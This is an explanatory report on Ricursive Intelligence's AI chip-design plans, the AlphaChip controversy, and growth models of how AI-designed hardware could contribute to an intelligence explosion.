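# Ricursive Intelligence and the role of AI-designed chips in an intelligence explosion

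## What is Ricursive Intelligence, and what is the hardware feedback loop?

Ricursive Intelligence is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI systems to design computer chips. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, two former Google researchers, founded it in 2025. They plan to create a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, developers use those chips to train better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. This is a chip-technology loop, in which AI gains computing power by improving the quality of chips through research and design. AI could also contribute to its own progress through two other loops, one through software and one through the building of more chip factories.

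The general idea dates to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay about a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now means a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems.

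Good's argument is about designing machines. A better software design is very nearly a better machine, since someone only has to run the new program. But a chip design is a file, and it takes many physical steps to turn that file into a computer that can train a model.

### How a chip gets made

Engineers begin designing a chip by specifying what it must do, how fast and on how much power. They then choose an architecture, the arrangement of processors, memory and connections that should meet those targets. In logic design, they write the architecture as code, usually at the "register-transfer level" (RTL), which defines how data move between registers, the chip's small data stores, at each tick of its clock. During verification, which overlaps with logic design, they simulate the logic and check it mathematically, because the transistors can't be changed once the chip is made. Software then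 translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the wires between them.

The next step is to lay out the netlist on the silicon. Engineers start with floorplanning, which means deciding where to put the circuit's large blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. Layout software then fits the small gates, called standard cells, around the macros and draws the wires. *DiversePlace* (2026), a paper on placement by AI, points out that the macros' positions constrain nearly everything that follows, including the routing of wires and the effort to get signals to arrive on time. Engineers repeat these steps until the layout meets its targets. Then comes tape-out, when they send the finished design to the fab, the factory that makes chips.

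Design ends at tape-out, and manufacturing and deployment follow. The fab makes masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers. A packaging factory then cuts the wafers into separate chips, tests them and mounts them on a base that supplies power and connections. AI chips are usually mounted right beside stacks of fast memory. The packaged chips can't train anything until they are installed in servers in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. An AI system that designs chips faster shortens the stages up to tape-out.

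### The company and its promises

Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced its launch on 2 December 2025, with $35 million from a round led by Sequoia Capital at a $750 million valuation. Less than two months later, Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $300 million round at a $4 billion valuation. Nvidia's venture capital arm took part, according to Ricursive's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $335 million in total and had fewer than ten employees.

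Goldie told Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, that chip design now takes two to three years and that Ricursive's approach compresses it "from years to weeks". Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (Chahal, Mhatre and Cader, 2026) repeats that figure. Sequoia went further and asked what would happen if design took days. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that a 3-nanometre chip costs $600–650 million to design and that human labour accounts for roughly 50–70% of design costs. Weeks and days are targets stated by the company and its investors, none of whom has pointed to a whole chip that Ricursive designed at that pace.

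The business plan is called "designless". Firms such as Nvidia are already "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. A designless firm would outsource the design too, though it would still need a manufacturer. Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence* describes an offer in which the client would choose which trade-offs matter to it and Ricursive would return a design ready to build.

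Mirhoseini expects the first customers to be companies that already design chips, including Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. Firms with a large enough computing workload but no chip design team would follow. The feedback loop in the strict sense would begin in a later phase, when, Goldie suggested to The New York Times, Ricursive could build its own chips, train its own models and let the two evolve together. Until then, any benefit to Ricursive's own AI would have to come through chips that its customers make and sell.

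The founders also want chips and AI models to fit each other better. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview, Mirhoseini argues that AI methods change faster than anyone can design chips for them, so developers run today's models on hardware designed for something else. Faster design would let engineers develop a chip and a model together. If that works, each chip would do more useful work as well as arrive sooner. Ricursive plans to use language models for the stages that resemble writing code and specialised optimisers for the geometric ones, with artificially generated designs as training data because clients' designs are private. Div Garg, who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco, was more cautious about AI that improves AI, telling The New York Times that the existing examples "work well for very specific tasks".

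### AlphaChip

The best evidence that the founders can do any of this is AlphaChip, a project they began at Google in 2018. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their method produced a chip floorplan in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. They described the resulting floorplans as equal or superior to those made by humans in power consumption, performance and area.

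AlphaChip relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The software first lays a grid over the empty chip area and bundles the standard cells into clusters. The agent then sets down the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, a separate routine arranges the clusters, and the program computes a "proxy cost". In the settings that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used to test the method, the formula was

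proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

and the agent's reward was the negative of that number. Density measures how tightly the parts crowd together, and congestion measures how badly the wires compete for room. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a great many practice layouts to learn from. Google's answer is pre-training: AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

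The cost is a "proxy" because a layout's real qualities can be measured only after full routing, which takes too long to run for every practice attempt. The founders' first agent minimised a simple estimate of wire length that academics favour. Goldie recalls that Google's chip engineers were "kind of angry" to see results on a number they did not care about. The two teams then developed fast approximations together and checked them against a commercial design tool.

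Google used the result in its tensor processing unit (TPU), the company's in-house AI chip. Engineers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks, and the person responsible for each block could use AlphaChip's layout or keep a human one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* names three generations, the v5e, the v5p and Trillium, and reports that with each generation AlphaChip laid out more blocks and saved more wire relative to the human team. Goldie says Google has since used it in another generation, which brings the founders' count to four. That count is somewhat uncertain, because *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), in which Goldie and colleagues defend AlphaChip, calls the original three "additional", which suggests there was an earlier one. MediaTek has also adapted the method for its own chips.

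AlphaChip is limited evidence for the loop for two reasons. It handled only one part of physical design, as Mirhoseini readily says, and did not do architecture, logic or verification. Goldie also attributes its improvement from one TPU generation to the next to its growing training set of chip blocks. The loop requires better TPUs to have made AlphaChip better at designing TPUs, which nobody has shown.

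### The dispute over the *Nature* paper

Researchers have long and bitterly disputed whether AlphaChip beats older methods at all. The first challenge came from inside Google, where a 2022 study, *Stronger Baselines*, concluded that AlphaChip did worse than a well-built version of simulated annealing. This decades-old technique makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts fewer changes for the worse as it runs. Cheng and colleagues, working outside Google, then tried to reproduce AlphaChip and had to reverse-engineer two missing components. In 2023 they also found that annealing did better. An expert retracted a *Nature* commentary that had praised the 2021 AlphaChip paper, and the journal warned readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims.

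In September 2024, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum from the authors. Google released a pre-trained version of the model at the same time and named it AlphaChip. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google says the journal's investigation "found entirely in our favor". Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and the most persistent critic, was not persuaded, and said in *Communications of the ACM* that the method is "not better than annealing" and is slower.

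Goldie and colleagues replied that the outside test was unfair. They objected that it was not peer-reviewed, skipped pre-training, may have stopped training too soon in some cases, used older chip technologies, and gave the method too little computing power. The pre-training objection is the most serious, because AlphaChip's main selling point is that it learns from experience.

By November 2025 Cheng and colleagues had redone the work with these complaints in mind. They started from Google's pre-trained model, doubled the training time, raised the number of data-collection processes from 26 to 256 and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Across nine test cases (three designs, each in three technologies), annealing gave shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better in six on total negative slack, a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines.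 On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five cases out of six. For one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours (counting each graphics processor as ten CPUs), compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for a commercial tool from Cadence.

The same researchers also tested the proxy by ranking thirty AlphaChip layouts with low proxy costs, first by that cost and then by their measured quality after full routing. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and below 0.1 for both timing measures. This seems to conflict with Goldie's account of checking the approximations against a commercial tool, but they could both be true if the proxy can separate bad layouts from decent ones but is of little use for choosing among the good ones.

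The retest used public designs, while Google's evidence concerns TPU blocks that outsiders cannot see, and it left out a newer version of the software that combines the agent with another placement tool. So it does not show that the TPU engineers chose badly. But neither the data nor the code behind the 2021 paper is fully available, and as of November 2025 no outside group had confirmed the paper's central claims. It seems fair to accept that AlphaChip supplied layouts for working chips, and to doubt that it beats the best older methods. The Cadence tool placed that same processor design in about twenty minutes. If conventional software is that quick, computation was never the slow part of floorplanning, and any large time saving has to come from sparing engineers rounds of revision or from other stages of design.

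### Ripple-65B and the missing chip

In November 2026 Ricursive released a language model, Ripple-65B Preview (Seyfferth, *Ricursive*, on the German trade site Dr. Web, 5 November 2026). The model has 65 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download them. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports a score of 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The previous best American model with downloadable parameters, Reflection Beam, scored slightly lower, at 80.1, with 501 billion parameters, about eight times as many.

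Ricursive puts its full research and development cost at $32 million, a tenth of what it estimates Beam cost. The Beam estimate is rough because it is based on press reports of Reflection's spending on computing power and on the eight weeks that Beam took to train.

Ripple is a general-purpose variant of the private model behind Ricursive's chip-design platform. Its skill at coding should help with the stages of chip design that consist of writing code, but Ricursive published no chip-design results alongside the model. Ripple also doesn't demonstrate the hardware feedback loop, because Ricursive's engineers designed its architecture to train and run efficiently on existing Nvidia hardware. The largest gain they report came from software changes to the model, its training recipe and its data, which in small-scale trials gave similar performance on code with up to sixteen times less computing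 power.

The loop would close only if Ricursive's AI designed a chip, a fab made it, and someone trained a better model on it. The company had no commercial chip on the market in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B valuation tests investor faith in AI-designed chips*. No public report of a tape-out or sale seems to have appeared by early December, though a client could have taped out a design confidentially. The founders had hoped to offer a first product within about a year of their launch, but they described it as a tool to speed up other chip designers' work, so the first chip designed with it may well carry a customer's name.

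## Which kinds of intelligence explosion need better or more chips?

If Ricursive's loop did close, its importance would depend on what else was driving AI progress. AI would need no new chips if it could improve its own software fast enough, but a great many if it had run out of software improvements. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine these possibilities in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI.

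### Three loops and three explosions

The paper describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, which Ricursive hopes to close, AI improves the quality of chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by doing all the work, from mining raw materials to building and running fabs. Both chip loops feed back into AI because more computing power lets developers train more capable models and run more copies of them. Those copies can then work on the next round of chips.

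The authors expect the software loop to start first and the chip-production loop last, with earlier loops continuing as later ones begin. This gives three kinds of explosion. In a software explosion, AI's improvements to software are enough for rapid progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, but people can still build and run the factories. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, including chip production.

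Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and because AI companies already have what they need to automate it. They can study their own researchers at work, generate their own training data and benefit from the results within months. Specialists outside those companies hold much of the knowledge behind chip technology, and they pass it on from master to apprentice. The tasks in chip technology are also more varied, and testing a new hardware idea takes a physical experiment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

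Events since then fit the first step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chip design may also be easier to automate than most of chip technology, since software can simulate a circuit and score a layout before anyone builds it. But it has the same data problem, so Ricursive plans to train on artificial designs.

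### When a loop accelerates

A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. Replacing human researchers with AI might give progress one large boost, after which each improvement would take longer to find than the last. The outcome depends on the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input includes all past research effort.

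*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains why the threshold is one. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested as input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, it must produce 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces 50, growth rises to 1.25%. If it produces only 30, growth falls to 0.75%. The paper gives human history as an example of accelerating growth, because more people meant more farmers and more inventors of better farming methods. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 60 to double from 1.6 billion.

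Chan and colleagues put the same idea into an equation for software:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one.

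Chan and colleagues take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from historical data on three areas of AI research. With those values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that returns stay that high and that nothing else slows progress. It also leaves out the time it takes to train a model, and a version for hardware would have to include the much longer time it takes to make chips.

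Returns must eventually fall below one as a technology nears its physical limits, so the room for growth matters too. Forethought measures that room in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Forethought calls its estimates very rough.

| Loop | Time lag | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
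|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to print chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years, to build fabs | About 80% | About 5 |

The feedback loops with the longest lags are also the most likely to accelerate, which requires returns above one. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so chip production starts with returns of about one before the robots invent anything. For chip technology, the authors rely on the high historical returns to hardware research. Their estimate for software is closer to the threshold, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

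Combining loops raises the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three. Davidson and colleagues add the loops' returns, so a software loop at 0.7 and a chip-technology loop at 0.5 would accelerate together even though neither could alone. The combined chances are not higher because they expect the returns to rise and fall together. For instance, if extra intelligence turns out not to speed up research much, every loop is weaker. If the chances for software and chip technology were independent, at least one of the two loops would be strong enough about 83% of the time, even before adding their returns.

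All of these percentages apply only if AI has already taken over the relevant work, and they don't account for human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict. The authors say the chances are lower when everything is considered, but they don't give a figure.

The estimates of room for growth vary in quality. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) bases its estimate for chip production on energy. AI chips used perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more.

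The software figure is much shakier. Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that an AI at the level of top humans will take 10^29 calculations to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, giving a range of nine to fifteen, with twelve in the middle. OscarD, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the paper, accepted the energy estimate but called the other two "super speculative".

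### Where chip design fits

Ricursive's design work is only one part of the chip-technology loop, which also includes research at TSMC and at ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The 65% chance and the six orders of magnitude are estimates for the whole loop, and the authors give no separate estimate for design.

They do separate the time lags in an appendix. A fab can often start printing a new design without delay, but it can't use a better lithography machine until ASML has built it and engineers have installed it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) similarly lists better designs for existing manufacturing processes and new processes for making faster chips as two different feedback loops. Ricursive is working on better designs, the quicker of the two loops.

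Even so, a new design has little effect until enough chips have been made. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. Developers could shorten the wait by giving their largest training runs a bigger share of the new chips. Cutting design time from years to weeks, as Ricursive promises, would not shorten those 12 months of production.

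Design may also have less room to improve than the table suggests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, which covers only about two of the six orders of magnitude. The other four would need a different technology that approaches Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Forethought calculates that a chip at that limit could do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. A system that arranges conventional circuits, however well, can't get there by itself, and even the first two orders of magnitude would probably depend partly on better manufacturing.

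The authors estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, the improvement left in the current paradigm would produce about two-thirds of one such jump. This probably understates the potential of better design somewhat, because the estimate covers only energy efficiency, and a chip can also improve by becoming cheaper to make.

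In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that "months" is too short a lag for chip technology because ASML's improvements often require new fabs, and the authors agreed. Their appendix gives two reasons why the slow parts of a loop need not hold back the rest. The first is that AI will automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress will shorten the other lags. The second is that the slow parts often contribute little. The second reason applies to basic materials science, which the authors consider a minor source of progress, but not to lithography, because they name ASML's research alongside chip design as one of the larger sources. A fast chip-technology loop therefore also depends on AI finding ways to build and install lithography machines sooner, which is a separate problem from chip design.

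### Three scenarios, and who holds power in them

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, improvements in software and chip technology, even together, are not enough to make AI progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at about the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress and speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Better chip design would help, but the explosion would have to wait for robots and factories.

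In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the hardware loops take over later, slowly at first. A company like Ricursive would probably matter most at this point, because AI developers would be short of easy software gains and looking for the next-quickest source of improvement. The authors expect developers to turn to chip designs that existing fabs can print without refitting.

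In the rapid scenario, a software explosion of six or more orders of magnitude takes place within months. The resulting AI then shortens the lags in both chip loops, so the later explosions start fast. AI that capable could presumably design chips without help from a specialist company, so a head start in chip design would be worth much less.

The reader who raised the ASML problem also thought a full-stack explosion would look more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy than like robots making chips, if only because the chips would need so much energy. The authors accepted this too, and said they had explained the point badly. The reader still expected a deliberate push on chip production to account for most of the acceleration.

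Each kind of explosion would give power to different groups. The owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, would control a software explosion, and a single company could get far ahead of everyone else. In an AI-technology explosion, those owners would depend on the semiconductor supply chain, which would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands indirect influence. Faster chip design wouldn't remove that dependence. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, across mining, construction and energy. The authors think it would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

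### The case for setting hardware aside

Several recent analyses leave hardware out at first. Chan and colleagues focus on software because AI is improving quickly at software research and developers can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas hardware gains typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Davidson, a coauthor, also put software first in his earlier paper. The choice concerns which explosion could come soonest. Chan and colleagues add in their conclusion that AI-driven improvements in hardware could make an explosion "all the more likely", and they cite Goldie and Mirhoseini's account of AlphaChip as an example of AI already aiding chip design.

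Whether an intelligence explosion needs better or more chips depends on how strong the software loop is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or in the computing power used for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and the gain has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. They stress that the estimate is rough and that the gain has been increasing, so it may yet reach 15%. If it doesn't, an explosion would need better or more chips. They also point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power, which suggests that even the software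 loop may need new hardware to keep going.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* goes further and argues that there is stronger evidence for the hardware loop than for the software loop. It contrasts people who expect a software-led explosion lasting 3–12 months with those who expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5–20 years. In its hardware loop, more chips run more AI workers, the workers earn more revenue, and the revenue buys more chips. But this loop can work with chips that humans design at today's pace. Faster or better design would add to it by letting each round of spending buy more computing power.

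## What do growth models say about automating chip research?

Researchers can use growth models to estimate the effect of better chip design, because the models track software research, hardware research and spending together. Tom Davidson built an early one in 2023 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how fast developers increase the effective compute in their largest training run. Effective compute is the quality of the software multiplied by the number of calculations a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI doesn't speed up research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does.

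Hardware research looks very productive in this model. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research coincided with about five doublings of calculations per dollar, compared with about 1.25 doublings for software. But the effect of faster spending growth arrives slowly, because cumulative spending includes decades of past research. If growth in annual spending rose from 5% to 17% a year, growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10%.

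Davidson also included a delay between designing a chip and releasing it commercially, with a best guess of one year. This averages over designs that existing fabs can print and improvements that need a new fab, which might take two and a half years.

### A condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), derive a general test. Their model has four sectors. One produces goods and services, and the other three do research on software, on hardware and on general technology, meaning whatever else makes the economy more productive. Better software and better chips both increase effective compute, which lets AI do more research in every sector. Higher output also pays for more chips. Growth is "explosive" when the growth rate itself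 keeps rising, which happens if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's work that AI has automated: f_Y for goods and services, f_S for software research, f_H for hardware research and f_A for research on general technology. As before, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, but each field now has its own β. The symbol α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, in producing goods.

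To see where the terms come from, suppose effective compute rises by 1%. AI does a share f_H of hardware research, so that research speeds up by f_H percent. This improves chips by f_H/β_H percent before the growing difficulty of new ideas cancels the speedup. Software improves by f_S/β_S percent in the same way. The automated part of the economy produces f_Y percent more output, and so f_Y percent more money for chips. General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent, and dividing by (1−α) accounts for the extra buildings and machines that a richer economy buys. All four gains increase effective compute. If they add up to more than the original 1%, growth accelerates.

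### How little automation it takes

With β_S at about 1 and β_H at about 0.2, the condition gives some surprising results.

| What AI has automated | Software term | Hardware term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| All software research | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | At least 1.30 |

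Automating a fifth of hardware research adds as much to the total as automating all of software research, because hardware ideas have become harder to find much more slowly than software ideas. With 20% of the work automated, doubling effective compute increases hardware research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. Doubling the quality of chips makes the next improvement about 15% harder. These two effects cancel, so growth holds steady, and any further automation makes it accelerate.

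Passing the threshold does not make growth fast, though. Suppose AI had automated 30% of hardware research and nothing else, and chips were doubling in quality every two years. Each doubling would then take about 93% as long as the one before. Forethought roughly estimates that chip technology has room to improve by six orders of magnitude, or about 20 doublings. Those doublings would take about 22 years, and the last one would still take six months.

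Software is close to the threshold for accelerating on its own, so small changes in β_S matter a great deal. Davidson's earlier figure of 1.25 doublings is equivalent to a β_S of 0.8, at which automating 80% of software research would be enough to reach that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues get returns of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. But they also list an estimate that efficiency has improved tenfold a year, which would double the returns and let software accelerate with only half the work automated. If that estimate is right, an explosion could start without any contribution from chip research. If β_S is slightly above 1, even fully automated software research would slow down without help from another sector.

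The last row of the table is the case that Davidson and colleagues simulate. When AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which the modelled quantity goes to infinity. Nobody expects that literally, but it marks a period of extremely fast growth. Hardware research supplies most of the margin above 1, even though AI does only 5% of it. The larger assumption is that AI does all the software research.

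The other difficulty is bottlenecks. The simple condition assumes that abundant automated work can make up for a shortage of human work indefinitely, which may not be true of real research. The Open Philanthropy report's best guess is that automating 20% of research tasks could at most double the pace of research, no matter how many AI workers did those tasks. Automating 50% could raise it at most eightfold, and 75% about 64-fold. Once research reaches the limit for a given level of automation, extra computing power can't speed it up further unless more tasks are automated. Davidson and colleagues conclude that their result survives bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That isn't guaranteed, since the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest for AI.

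### Is chip design the same thing as hardware research?

A β_H of 0.2 means that each doubling of cumulative research yields five doublings of chip quality, the figure from Davidson's 2023 model. It also matches the estimate for semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They compared growth in the number of transistors on a chip with research spending at chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, so the estimate covers manufacturing processes and machinery as well as design. The number of transistors on a chip has grown largely because fabs learned to print smaller ones, and rearranging a circuit does not shrink its transistors.

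Chip design alone therefore can't be substituted for hardware research in the condition. If design made up 20% of the research, automating all of it would reach the threshold, but this calculation assumes that the parts of hardware research can replace one another and that design alone has the returns the whole industry earned together. A fairer test would give design its own β. For a single field on its own, the share that AI must automate equals β, so a β of 0.5 for design would require automating half of it, and a β above 1 would make even full automation insufficient. The model has only one hardware term, so it can't be used to determine which value is closer to the truth. AlphaChip, which the paper cites as an example of AI helping with hardware, automated one step of one stage of design.

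Cunningham and colleagues analyse a similar problem in software, where AI improves one algorithm but not another that the system also needs. If the total computation is the sum of what the two algorithms use, progress comes as a "growth spurt" and then stalls. Chip progress could stall in a similar way. Suppose better design can eliminate half the cost of a calculation, but only better manufacturing can reduce the other half. Perfect design would then halve the cost, and after that chips would improve only as fast as manufacturing did.

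Hardware research also needs physical capital, such as laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines. The 2023 model reserved a fixed fraction of research tasks for this capital. Davidson's "wild guess" was that without more of it, unlimited AI labour would speed up hardware progress about 100-fold at most. The NBER condition has no term for this capital.

It also has no manufacturing delay. Its terms are all shares and ratios, so the result is the same whether a new chip takes a week or three years to reach a data centre. That is reasonable for a test of whether growth accelerates, but the six-year date seems to depend on chips arriving without any fixed delay. With β_S at 1, automated software research by itself gives steady exponential growth, and everything else in the condition works by putting better or more chips into use. If those chips always took some minimum time to arrive,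 growth could still accelerate but could not reach a singularity.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Full automation of software research might also be worth less than it appears. AI systems doing research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run, and a laboratory with ten times as many of them might not have enough for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power.

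Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and extra researchers can compensate for a lack of chips by choosing their experiments more carefully. An explosion could then happen on existing chips if AI labour grows quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

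Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose during this period, while the price of computing power fell steeply. In the first version of the analysis, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power was associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

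The second version counts experiments rather than raw computing power. Researchers often need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones, and as those models grow, each such test takes more computing power. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

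Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold, under a different calculation of computing prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

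If labour can replace computing power, AI can improve its own software on existing chips, and better chips help the software loop but aren't necessary. If it can't, the supply of computing power limits how fast software improves, even after AI has taken over all the research. In the middle case, where σ equals 1, experiments have a fixed weight in research. If that weight were a half, the contribution of fully automated software research to the NBER condition would fall from 1 to 0.5, and chips would have to make up the difference.

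In the second version, more chips would relieve the research bottleneck only if the developer spent a larger share of them on experiments. A developer that doubled both its research compute and the size of its largest training run could run no more near-frontier experiments than before, though the larger run itself would produce a stronger model.

### Why the length of a loop matters

Ord argues that growth models of this kind neglect the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 helps explain the argument. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1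 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which never exceeds four years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into that time, and computing speed would go to infinity.

Solomonoff's example leaves out the rising difficulty of research, but this is a small problem. With a β_H of 0.2 and all hardware research automated, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the series would add up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. The bigger problem is that the example assumes a doubling can eventually take a day, then a minute, then a microsecond, even though somebody has to make the faster chips before any AI can run on them.

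The next table shows what happens to Solomonoff's example if a doubling can never take less than some minimum time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 3 years | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4× | Infinite | – |
| 3 months | 4× | 32× | 512× |
| 1 year | 4× | 8× | 16× |

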